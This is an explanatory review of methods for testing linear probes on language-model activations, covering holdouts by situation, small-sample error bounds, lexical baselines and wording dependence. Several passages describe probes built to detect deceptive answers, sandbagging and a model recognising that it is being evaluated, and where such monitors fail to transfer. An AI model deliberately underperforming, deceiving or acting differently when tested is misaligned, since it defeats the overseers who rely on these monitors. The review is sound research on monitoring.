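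Řeháček and colleagues measured how well their probes agreed with oncologists' grades on about 90 real queries, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The probes reached 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, compared with 0.78 and 0.96 between two oncologists. These results are respectable but somewhat inflated, because the team tried 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction and reported the one that scored best for each scale on these same queries. For psychological urgency, the 13 scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. The team acknowledges this bias, which they could have avoided by choosing the combination on a separate set of real queries.

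On the topic sensitivity scale, no high-grade query had a partner on the same topic, and 82% were compared with the average of all low-grade queries. As a result, the direction mostly separated clinical topics from administrative ones. Topic accounted for 81% of the variance in its scores, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency. The direction still reached an agreement of 0.49 on topic clusters absent from training, presumably because the difference between clinical and administrative matters carries over to new clusters. Balanced stories are therefore still needed when the data is split by topic.

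This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because the sensitivity scale grades the topic itself and would correlate with topic under any method. A better comparison would build the urgency probes with and without pairs. Still, a further test supports the paired probes. Changing a query's medical urgency while keeping its topic moved the score 3.7 times as far as a paraphrase did. The ratio was 6.2 for psychological urgency but only 1.9 for topic sensitivity.

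Řeháček and colleagues also shuffled the grades query by query, and performance fell to chance. As with the stories, this control can't detect topic leakage, so the protection against it comes from splitting by cluster. That protection depends on how well the clustering separates topics, since two neighbouring clusters about the same illness could still end up on opposite sides of the split.

### Twenty situations are a small sample

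When the claim is about new situations, the sample size is the number of situations. With no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 200 independent stories, this gives the 1.5% from the earlier calculation. But the 200 stories cover only 20 situations, and for $n = 20$ the limit is 13.9%. It also limits something different, namely the share of situations in which the probe would mislabel at least one of ten stories. Even if the probe failed in one situation out of ten, there would be a 12% chance of drawing 20 situations without a failure. With 100 situations and no errors, the limit would be 3.0%, and reaching 1.5% takes about 200 situations. (All these limits are approximate, because cross-validation uses several probes with overlapping training sets.)

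Writing more stories about the same situations helps only to the extent that mistakes within a situation are unrelated. Baygin and colleagues give a standard approximation for the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of stories, $m$ the number per situation, and $\rho$ the correlation between results within a situation. For 200 stories with ten per situation, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 200 if $\rho = 0$, 54 if $\rho = 0.3$ and 20 if $\rho = 1$. A probe with no mistakes provides no data for estimating $\rho$, so counting situations is the safe choice.

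Below 100%, resampling gives a confidence interval:

1. Draw 20 situations at random from the 20 in the collection, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each one drawn, take all ten of its held-out results, and compute the accuracy over the 200 results.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies.

Suppose a probe labels every story correctly in 16 situations but only half of them in the other four. Its accuracy is 90%. Treating the 200 stories as independent gives an interval of about 86% to 94%, while resampling by situation gives 80% to 97.5%. The average also doesn't show the most useful finding, that the probe does no better than guessing in a fifth of the situations.

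If the probe makes no mistakes, it scores 100% on every resample and the resampling interval shrinks to a single point, so the 13.9% limit is more informative. Anyone who retrains the probe on each resample has to keep all copies of a situation in the same fold, or the probe will again be tested on situations it was trained on.

### Are grouped scores too low?

A holdout by situation can make a probe look worse than it will be in use. Max Little raised this objection to holding out whole patients, and ecologists have had a similar argument about holding out whole regions when testing maps.

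Roberts and colleagues favour holding out whole regions. In one simulation, they created 100 landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, where four environmental variables determined how common a species was. They trained a model on each landscape and treated its error on the other 99 as the true error. Random folds gave error estimates that were much too low, while holding out large blocks of cells gave estimates much closer to the truth. They concede that holding out a block can remove the only examples of certain conditions from the training data. The model then has to extrapolate, and the error estimate is too high if later use won't require that. They also accept that random folds can be fair when a model will only make predictions about the individuals or groups it trained on.

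Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They used an existing map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin, which gave them a value for every square kilometre. They drew training samples of 500 cells in three ways, 500 times each, and treated a model's error over the whole area as the true error. Random folds estimated this error with almost no bias when the sample was spread over the area, but underestimated it when the sample was clustered. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in all three cases, especially a version that removed all training points within 350 km of each test point.

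These results are compatible because Roberts and colleagues define the true error as the error on other landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues define it as the error over the area that supplied the training points. Neither experiment shows that one way of splitting the data is right for every use.

Random folds are the right choice if a probe will only be used on situations that appear in its training data. For example, a company might train call-centre staff with 20 scripted scenarios and want a probe to detect fear in their written replies. A holdout by scenario would then underestimate the probe's accuracy, because it would test the probe on unfamiliar scenarios, which never come up in use.

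A monitor for open-ended conversations is different. The training stories form a clustered sample, with ten stories about each of 20 situations and none about most others. This resembles the case in which even Wadoux and colleagues found random folds too optimistic, because every test point had training points nearby and most of the map did not. They mention leaving out whole clusters as a possible remedy but expect it to overestimate the error. With stories, that seems likely if many later texts are about familiar situations. If a share $p$ of them is, the expected accuracy is roughly

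$$A = p\,A_{\text{random}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{grouped}}$$

With scores of 100% and 90% and $p = 0.3$, this gives 93%. The hard part is knowing $p$.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend measuring the error on a fresh random sample of locations, which removes the need to choose folds. According to Nowosad, Meyer and colleagues (2026), researchers agree that this is ideal but still disagree about what to do when no such sample exists. Experimenters who use generated stories can get a fresh sample more easily than most ecologists, because a language model can write test stories about new situations. They could list several hundred situations, then draw 20 at random for training and another 100 for a final test. This would give an unbiased estimate of the probe's accuracy on the listed situations, though someone still has to decide what to list.

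## What happens to probe scores when whole groups are held out?

Researchers who hold out whole groups have reported results ranging from no measurable change in score to predictions worse than a constant guess. The result depends mainly on whether the classes differ in the same way in every group and on how closely the held-out groups resemble the training groups.

### Scores that barely move

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compared the two kinds of folds directly. They gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They then used a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the text contained a planted error. Each of the 500 base problems occurs both with and without an error, so the design is crossed, with problems in place of situations.

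The AUC was between 0.991 and 0.997 on random folds, and between 0.992 and 0.998 with whole problems held out. None of the five models (counting Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning as two) changed by more than 0.003, and four scored slightly higher with whole problems held out. These differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between folds.

Although these scores are high, a large loss of separation would still have lowered them noticeably. In the bell-curve model, the largest drop, from 0.995 to 0.992, corresponds to the separation falling from about 3.6 to 3.4 standard deviations. If the separation had halved, the AUC would have dropped to about 0.90. The small size of the drops is therefore good evidence that the probes didn't rely on recognising individual problems.

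We should also expect this from the way Goel and colleagues made the data. A program planted the errors using five fixed rules, such as adding one to the right answer or multiplying it by ten, so the difference between a clean text and a corrupted one is much the same in every problem. By contrast, a language model that invents a dying father for one situation and a late wife's workshop for another gives the probe far more situation-specific detail to learn.

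The groups may also have been too narrow. Goel and colleagues grouped by problem, but only 12 templates generated the 500 problems, about 42 each on average. Almost every test problem must therefore have shared a template with training problems and differed from them only in its numbers, although Goel and colleagues write that grouping by problem prevents such sharing. Holding out whole templates would be stricter. In another strict test, they trained the probe on four of the error recipes and tested it on the fifth, and the AUC stayed above 0.91 for every model and recipe.

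Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study of political censorship in mostly Chinese language models, reports perfect scores on held-out groups for some models. The probes had to distinguish 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party from 24 matched controls. The sensitive prompts cover six topics, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong, and each fold held out one topic together with its controls. At the best layer, the probes scored 100% on three of eight models and between 93.8% and 99.0% on the other five.

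Some of this success is real, because probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored only about 50% on held-out prompts. The sensitive prompts must therefore have something in common across topics. The eight models scored between 73% and 100% with ordinary stratified folds, so holding out topics caused no obvious loss. But the two sets of scores are hard to compare because Frank chose the best layer for each model.

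The differences between models are much less informative. Frank reports test folds of 2 to 8 prompts, but the total of 48 prompts and percentages such as 94% (15 out of 16) only fit folds of 4 to 16. On that reading, scores of 97.9% and 99.0% both come from a single mistake in 48 prompts. The averages differ because every topic counts equally, so a mistake lowers the average more in a small topic. The probes made no mistakes on three models, one mistake on each of three others, and three or four on each of the remaining two.

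A small sample can give some models perfect scores and not others. If all eight models had the same error rate of 3%, each would have a 23% chance of getting all 48 prompts right, and we would expect about two perfect scores. Frank is therefore wrong to rule out a small-sample artefact on the grounds that every model would then have a perfect score.

Frank reports bootstrap confidence intervals of zero width for the three perfect models. As with resampled situations, the intervals have no width because there are no mistakes to resample, so they don't show that mistakes are rare. With no mistakes in six topics, the 95% upper limit on the share of comparable topics with a mistake is 39%.

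Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores also inflates accuracy for some models. When accuracy on held-out topics is instead averaged over a fixed band of middle to late layers, it falls from 99.0% to 83.3% for Phi-4-mini and from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4. For the other six models, the difference is at most about six points.

### Scores that collapse

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested whether linear probes could predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a historical figure's year of death, from a language model's activations on the name. The data included 39,585 names of places and 37,539 names of historical figures. The paper ran the same analysis on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context.

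The score here is $R^2$, which compares the squared errors of the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ with those of a constant guess, the mean $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. On random splits, the $R^2$ for coordinates was between 0.48 and 0.89, depending on the source of the vectors. When Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, every score was negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.94. The held-out scores for year of death were a little better. Holding out five blocks of death years in turn lowered the $R^2$ from 0.78 on a random split to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, and from 0.70 to 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B.

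A negative $R^2$ looks like a probe that is worse than ignorant, but under this kind of split it is roughly what ignorance produces. Suppose there are five equally large groups, and every item in a group has the same value, which differs from the overall mean by $m$. A probe that has learned nothing about the held-out group might guess the mean of the other four groups, which is $m/4$ on the wrong side of the overall mean. Its error is $5m/4$, and so

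$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{4}\right)^2 \approx -0.56$$

Variation within groups brings this baseline closer to zero, but it stays negative. Compared with that, Llama-2-7B's score of 0.19 is a small success, because some of what the probe learned about other periods carried over to a period excluded from its training data.

Barenholtz also shows why random splits were so much easier. Differences between countries account for 96–97% of the variance in coordinates, so a predictor given only a place's true country reaches an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A probe can therefore score very well by learning roughly where each country is. Holding out a continent removes nearly all of its countries from training, so the probe can't learn where those countries are.

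We shouldn't expect emotion probes to fail like this just because a situation is new. Coordinates are nested in continents, so holding out Africa removes every example of an African latitude and longitude. In a crossed set of stories, the 16 training situations still contain many examples of grief and fear, so the comparison fits a nested set much better.

Scores can also fall a long way without reaching chance. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise deceptive answers in role-playing scenarios. They tested it on three other data sets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). The AUC was 0.874 on one insider-trading set, 0.706 on the other and 0.606 on sandbagging, an average of 0.73. Probes trained on these data sets themselves,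 and tested on examples left out of training, scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, an average of 0.92.

Testing on a new data set is a larger change than leaving one situation out of a story collection. The new data set can differ in its prompts, style and kind of deception, so a failure to transfer has more possible causes. The probes trained on the target data rule out one of these, that the activations for the new answers lack the information needed to separate honest from deceptive ones.

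### Emotion and social vignettes

For emotion stories, the cleanest comparison would take one crossed set on which a probe scores about 100% with random folds, then regroup the same stories into folds by situation. The vignettes in Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* (2026) would allow something close to this. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes that convey eight emotions without emotion words. One describes a table set for two, with a photo and a small urn across from the woman's seat. Each emotion appears in three topic domains, with four vignettes in each. Grief, for example, comes from bereavement, a destroyed career or the end of a relationship. There are also 96 neutral vignettes from the same domains.

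On six models from the Llama and Gemma families, probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes with an AUC of about 1.000. Probes for all eight emotions scored between 0.933 and 0.989. The folds balanced the emotions but didn't keep each domain in a single fold. With five folds, when a grief vignette about bereavement is in the test fold, two or three others like it are typically in training. The eight-emotion scores could therefore depend partly on domain.

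Keeman's test across topics instead compared the overall similarity of activations. If an emotion affects activations in the same way across domains, grief vignettes from different domains should produce more similar activations than vignettes about different emotions. None of the 48 tests (eight emotions in six models) was significant after correction for the number of tests. But by Keeman's estimate, the tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so the results are weak evidence against a common signal. Overall similarity is also the wrong measure of what a probe can detect, because a probe can use a direction that contributes very little to that similarity.

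Keeman's second set gives a more useful result. It consists of 80 crowdsourced texts that cover the same eight emotions but do contain emotion words. Probes trained and tested on these texts had an AUC of 0.999 or 1.000. The table compares these probes' scores on the vignettes with those of probes trained on other vignettes.

| Model | Trained on vignettes, tested on vignettes | Trained on texts with emotion words, tested on vignettes |
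|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 0.987 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.989 | 0.943 |

Emotion probes with nearly perfect AUCs on their own texts scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on new ones. Keeman gives the chance level as 12.5%, but that applies to accuracy. Chance for AUC is 0.5, which makes 0.809 less impressive. The loss of the emotion words must explain part of the drop. That explanation is less plausible in the opposite direction, where the new texts contain additional clues. Probes trained on vignettes scored 0.924 to 0.961 on the crowdsourced texts, which is 0.04 to 0.08 below the probes trained on those texts. The new events probably contribute to that gap, but the change from a psychologist's prose to crowd workers' prose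 could too.

Barenholtz held out whole topics in a set of emotion stories, but only to test static word vectors. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a study of responsibility and blame, has the most systematic holdout by scenario. In one vignette, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building. The probes' task was to classify whether a given person acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it.

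The vignettes cover eight types of scenario, such as a company or a laboratory. Yu and colleagues held out each type in turn, with all its variants, and trained on the other seven. They also kept the Chinese and English versions in separate experiments, so no probe trained on a translation of a test story. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases) approached 90% for intention and duty, where chance is 50%. Foresight was harder to decode.

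These figures don't isolate the effect of the holdout. Yu and colleagues pooled the vignette results with results on stories adapted from Reddit posts, for which they used random folds. If each source supplied half of the cases, a pooled score of 85% could come from 85% on both, or from 75% on new scenario types and 95% on the Reddit stories. They also don't report a score for the vignettes on random folds, so the size of any drop is unknown.

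Even a separate score would need careful interpretation, because the same relationships between people recur across scenario types. In a chain of command, for instance, a person's role fixes some of the answers. A probe could learn which answers go with the role of commander and apply this to a scenario type that wasn't in its training data. Holding out whole relationships would test for this, but there are only three, so the probe would have to train on two.

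### How to read a drop

At least four things can produce a difference between a random-fold score and a grouped score, so the difference may not all be leakage.

Leakage from shared plots or near-duplicates may raise the random-fold score. Holding out whole groups removes this leakage, and swapping the labels by situation can show whether leakage alone is enough to produce a high score.

Part of the accuracy lost when situations are held out comes from training on fewer of them. In the earlier model with a common signal of squared length 10, a probe scores practically 100% on random folds and 89.6% when four of the 20 situations are held out. A probe trained on all 20 would score 91.6% on new situations. So two of the roughly ten points lost come from training on 16 situations instead of 20, and the experimenter would recover them by training a final probe on the whole collection.

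In an earlier paper, *Dive into the Chasm* (2024), Waldis, Hou and Gurevych systematically compared probe scores across a range of language models. They tested each model with topics shared between training and test sets and with topics held out, keeping the training sets the same size. The gap between the two scores varied considerably from model to model, so a drop measured on one model doesn't reliably predict the drop on another.

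The best comparison with stories would also match the number of training situations. For each test situation, one could train a probe on that situation's other stories plus 15 further situations, and a second probe on 16 further situations. Both would train on 16 situations and about the same number of stories, but only the first probe's training data would include the test situation. In the model, the first probe scores practically 100% and the second 89.6%. A learning curve is a simpler check. If accuracy on held-out situations is still rising between 10 and 16 training situations, the grouped score probably underestimates how well a probe trained on all the situations would do on new ones.

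Probe scores can drop because the held-out stories are more ambiguous, and so harder for any probe. This can't explain a drop between two complete cross-validations, because both score the same 200 stories once each. It can explain a drop when the test set is a single fixed group of situations or a new data set. To check for this, one can train another probe on the test material and score it by cross-validation, as Yoo and Skapars did. That probe may benefit from leakage within the test material, so its score may overestimate how well a probe can do there.

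The probe may have to extrapolate if the held-out group lies outside the range of the training data, as with Barenholtz's continents. For stories, one could use averaged text vectors to measure the distance from each held-out situation to the closest training situation, then check whether the mistakes are concentrated among the most distant ones. If so, the probe may be unreliable only for unusual situations.

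These causes can act together, and leakage and extrapolation are especially hard to separate. A probe that relies on hospitals to detect grief will do well on familiar situations and badly on distant ones, which fits both explanations. Scores for individual situations help by showing which ones the probe gets wrong.

A drop also doesn't show that the activations lack a common signal. Yoo and Skapars described the role-play activations by their 100 main directions of variation, then searched for a small set of directions on which a probe would transfer. They chose the directions using labelled examples from the target data, but always fitted the probe's weights on the role-play data. With 14 or 15 directions on average, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

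The role-play data therefore contained a much more general signal, but the original probe put too much weight on other things. The search used labels from the target data, so these scores are an upper bound on what one could achieve without those labels. When a language model chose 19 directions from descriptions of the role-play examples alone, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. So a low score on held-out situations is evidence against a particular way of training a probe, and only weaker evidence about the language model being probed.

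### How to read the absence of a drop

Two equal scores are most informative when both are below the ceiling and the groups are broad. In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic results, the scores are below the ceiling, but the groups are probably not broad.

If accuracy is 100% on both random folds and unseen situations, we can tell very little from it about whether the probe lost anything. Suppose the common signal in the constructed example has a squared length of 40. The separation between grief and fear is then about 12.8 standard deviations on random folds and 8.3 on unseen situations, because the holdout removed the third of the average score that came from shared situations. We would still expect perfect accuracy on 200 stories in both cases, since even the smaller separation gives only about one mistake in 58,000 stories.

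In this example, the perfect score on unseen situations is still a good result, since the probe works there. But it can't show that the probe didn't use shared situations in the earlier split. To find that out, the experimenter has to compare the separations from the two splits, using the same layer and penalty for both.

When scores are below perfect, there can be leakage even if a probe scores the same on random folds as with whole groups held out. On random folds, shared plots may raise the score by about as much as a surplus of training stories with the opposite label lowers it, which is only slightly. The effect of that surplus may be why four of the five models in the arithmetic study scored a little higher with whole problems held out, although chance explains differences of 0.001 to 0.003 just as well.

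A drop can also be hard to see in a small collection. With 20 situations, a probe that works in 19 of them and guesses in the last has an expected accuracy of 97.5%, or five mistakes in 200 stories. Since both splits test the same situations, it helps to subtract the two scores for each situation before averaging. If 19 differences are close to zero and one is 50 points, the average drop is only about 2.5 points, but the individual differences show the experimenter which situation's stories to read.

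## What can a probe that passes a holdout by situation still be reading?

A holdout by situation removes only the cues that belong to particular situations, such as the hospital in the missed-train stories. If grief stories are always a little longer than fear stories, or always take place in the evening, the probe can use that difference even in the held-out situations.

In the earlier model of a story's activation, such cues are part of the common signal $a$, which may have several components:

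$$a = a_{\text{emotion}} + a_{\text{words}} + a_{\text{format}} + a_{\text{writer}} + \dots$$

If the components are at right angles, their squared lengths add up, and accuracy on unseen situations depends only on the total. A total of 20 gives about 99% accuracy, even if none of it comes from the emotion. General unpleasantness can also be a component, so the grief-against-calm probe that classified 90% of fear stories as grief would do the same in new situations.

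### A format that goes with the label

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers, represents three types of reasoning differently. They used 250 existing benchmark tasks for each type: deductive tasks from LogiQA 2.0, inductive tasks from ARC-Challenge (science questions), and abductive tasks from αNLI, in which the model picks the better explanation of two observations. A logistic-regression probe on the prompt's last token identified the type of reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy at layer 32. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002.

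In this nested design, each type of reasoning comes from only one benchmark, so a probe could separate the types by recognizing the benchmark. LogiQA tasks have a passage and four answer options, while αNLI tasks have two options. Holding out questions or topics wouldn't remove this difference, because unseen LogiQA tasks have the same format. The permutation test doesn't address the problem either, since it only rules out chance.

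Sahoo and colleagues checked for format in four steps:

1. They trained a probe to name the benchmark instead of the type of reasoning. It also scored 100%, as it had to, because the two sets of labels are equivalent.
2. They gave a classifier only the number of answer options. It scored 33.3%, which they describe as partial separation, although it is the chance level for three classes. The figure is odd, because two options identify every abductive task, so the classifier should be able to reach 66.7%.
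3. They dropped αNLI and kept the two benchmarks with four options. The probe still separated them almost perfectly, so it didn't need the number of options.
4. They used a linear regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was about 33.5%.

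The fourth step is the paper's main evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. The benchmark determines the label, so a regression with the benchmark as a predictor removes the whole difference between the class averages, whatever that difference consists of. The probe's accuracy would probably have fallen to chance even if the model had three distinct modes of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that this step may remove real signal, and they leave a milder version, without the benchmark as a predictor, to future work.

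Two further tests suggest that the model reasons similarly on all three benchmarks, but neither is strong. When Sahoo and colleagues matched the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three types, 42.5% of the texts matched the intended type, compared with 33.3% by chance. They also added the difference between two types' average activations to the model's activations on at most 15 tasks it had got wrong. The model then solved 40% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added random directions instead (p = 0.286). With so few tasks, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

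The study shows that a perfect score with a significant permutation test can't establish whether a probe reads reasoning or format when the two always go together. Its title claims that format explains the whole score, but the study doesn't establish this. Testing that claim would require a crossed set, with every type of reasoning in every format, so that subtracting the format would leave the difference between the types intact.

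Emotion stories from a single prompt are safer in this respect, but their format can still vary with the emotion. A writer model might give frightened characters more dialogue and shorter paragraphs. A simple check is to train a classifier to predict the emotion from only a story's length, number of paragraphs and share of dialogue.

### How far fixed word vectors get

Anthropic's prompt bans the emotion word and its synonyms, but not other words associated with the emotion. A story about a desperate man can mention his arrest, his lost job and the wife who left him, and the words for these things often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text.

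Barenholtz measured how much this vocabulary reveals about a story's emotion, using 709 stories covering 12 emotions. Another researcher had generated the stories with a Qwen model and Anthropic's prompt. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its static word vectors, which discards word order and context, then computed the emotion directions as differences of means on 75 topics and tested them on the other 25.

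On the held-out topics, these directions separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of word vectors. Directions built from the vectors of the twelve emotion words alone, without any stories, reached 0.75 to 0.80. The result doesn't depend on this writer model's way of avoiding the banned words. In a separate test on Reddit comments with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

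The averages are still far from perfect, with 41–51% accuracy at picking among all twelve emotions, compared with 8.3% for uniform random guessing. Barenholtz ran no language model on these stories, so we don't know how much better a model's activations would have done. Telling grief from fear may also be easier than telling one emotion from eleven others.

Readers also learn about a character's grief from the words of a story, but not from the number of answer options. So if a lexical baseline scores well, that doesn't show that the probe has learned the wrong thing. The baseline shows how much of the probe's score could be achieved without processing the text in context. If the probe only matches the baseline, its score gives us no reason to credit the model with more than word associations.

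The pain sentences allow a more direct comparison because both kinds of score exist for them. In the natural-language set, averaged word vectors separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, about halfway between keyword counts (0.73) and the 25 language models (0.91 to 1.00). Averaged word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), whereas the language models' directions separated the two in every model.

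### The reply in the pain study

In the third version of *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the test with four sets of word vectors and got nearly the same AUC. In reply, they point to the direction's other properties, which word vectors don't reproduce.

| Measurement | Language models | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for pain against controls, natural-language set | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
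| Cosine between the pain directions from the two data sets | +0.61 | +0.14 to +0.30 |
| Harm to the model minus suffering of the user | +1.03 | −0.44 to +0.30 |
| Pain score of first-person pain sentences | +0.84 | +0.68 to +0.73 |
| Pain score of third-person pain sentences | −0.07 | +0.29 to +1.15 |

The cosine between the two directions is the most useful of these for checking whether a probe relies on surface cues. One data set uses a rigid template and the other free language, so a direction that depended on either set's wording should change a lot between them. The direction changes much less in the language models than in the word vectors.

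The gap between harm and suffering comes from the 420 conversations, in which users either mistreat the model or describe their own troubles. Both kinds of conversation use similar words, and an average of word vectors can't represent who is suffering. This also explains the last row of the table, where the language models' pain score drops sharply when a third person is in pain, while the score from three of the four sets of word vectors hardly drops or even rises.

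This is a good reply to the claim that averaged word vectors could explain everything, but it doesn't rule out every cue in the text. An average of word vectors can't capture cues that depend on who is addressing whom, including cues that have nothing to do with pain. Tagliabue and colleagues tested two such cues.

All the messages that mistreat the model address it as "you", so the first test used 60 friendly messages that do the same. These averaged −0.03 on the pain direction, compared with +0.43 for mistreatment and −0.35 for neutral conversations. Friendly messages therefore produce about 40% of the rise from neutral to mistreatment, possibly because they address the model directly. In the second test, users aimed the same insults at themselves, and the pain score rose about half as much above neutral. Direct address and insulting language may both contribute to the effect, but neither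 seems to account for all of it.

### One prompt, one direction

The instructions around a text usually stay the same from one situation to the next, so holding out situations can't show whether a probe depends on those instructions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) varied only the instructions. The probes in that study are meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They use the difference between average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and paired every evaluation framing with every ordinary-use framing, giving 36 pairs around identical task texts.

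Directions computed from two separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when both used the same pair of framings, but only 0.37 when the pairs differed. An experimenter who used a single pair and held out tasks would have found the direction almost perfectly reproducible, although different wording would have given a very different direction. Only 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the framings.

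The choice of wording could even reverse a conclusion. Noël correlated the probes' scores with the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models, and the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair of framings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign. Correlations over four models are unreliable, but these aren't just noise, because the trend for a given pair was largely the same on separate halves of the test items.

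The test set for these probes also contains a cue that grouping does not remove. Its positive examples are multiple-choice questions, and its negative examples are real requests from users. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUC of 0.993 when identical texts were kept in the same fold, and 0.994 without this grouping. The grouping could have made little difference, since 395 of the 400 texts were distinct. But even if the texts had been grouped by subject, words such as "choice" would still have been associated with one label and words such as "write" with the other.

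Another problem is that these probes are usually scored by their best result over all layers, ignoring its sign. Noël scored directions built from randomly flipped labels in the same way, and these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published values.

Adding test items doesn't fix a score's dependence on wording. Noël estimated how reliably the scores rank models. With one pair of framings, reliability was 0.018, far below the conventional standard of 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine pairs of framings would be enough to reach 0.80.

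Wording probably matters less for emotion stories than in Noël's design, because grief and fear stories differ throughout, while Noël's two classes differ only in framing. But a story collection usually comes from a single writing prompt, so a probe that detects grief in all 20 situations may still depend on that prompt's wording.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Lexical baselines are easier to use if we know how much room they leave for a probe to do better. *How High Is 0.6?* by Garg (2026) proposes two reference points. The floor $F$ is the best score from a restricted set of inputs chosen in advance, such as the words of a story without their order. The ceiling $C$ is the best score from the full input. The difference is the headroom, and a probe with score $R$ recovers this share of it:

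$$U = \frac{R - F}{C - F}$$

Garg defines these for numerical targets, where the floor is the share of the target's variance that the restricted inputs $O$ could explain at best:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The ceiling uses the full input instead of $O$. For labels such as emotions, accuracy can replace explained variance. If the ceiling is unknown, Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower $U$.

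Garg applied this to several published probes. One set of probes read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes' accuracy is little evidence that they read anything beyond the wording. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes, much as emotion stories are designed to reveal an emotion.

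Probes for whether a statement is true did much better. On comparisons of numbers, text features alone reached 0.97 to 0.99. But when Garg trained the text classifier on those comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. The probes therefore recovered 94% of the headroom between the text classifier's score and a perfect one. Changing the test material helped because the lexical cue no longer predicted the answer, but the probes still worked. Holding out situations can't remove the cue when the same vocabulary goes with grief in every situation, because those words still predict grief in the held-out stories.

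The share of headroom recovered is unreliable when the headroom is small or the baseline's score is uncertain. If a word-vector baseline scores 90% on the 20 held-out situations and the probe scores 96%, the probe recovers 60% of the headroom. But when we resampled the situations for a 90% score earlier, the interval ran from 80% to 97.5%. With that range for the baseline, the probe's share could be anything from 80% to −60%, even if we treat its 96% as exact. It is better to resample the situations for both classifiers together and report the difference between their scores.

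Braun (2026) had a similar problem in *Excess Separability* when trying to detect from activations whether a model saw a benchmark during training. Braun corrected for surface differences between the two sets of texts, but the correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the statistic would by chance. Accounting for this extra variation raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

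Braun also requires that nobody could tell the two sets apart from the text alone. This requirement makes sense for a property of the model's training history, but emotion stories cannot meet it, because a story that gave a reader no sign of grief would give the model none either. A lexical baseline that scores above chance is therefore no reason to discard a story set. The most useful test stories are those in which a reader can still recognize the emotion but the lexical baseline does badly.

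A weak baseline also makes the probe look better by comparison, so Braun recommends using the strongest classifier one can build from surface features. Word counts can miss associations that word vectors contain, and averaged word vectors can't distinguish "the son forgave the father" from "the father forgave the son".

### A second writer

When Garg trained the text classifier for user attributes on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90. Some of the wording that revealed a user's age or education was probably specific to the model that wrote the conversations.

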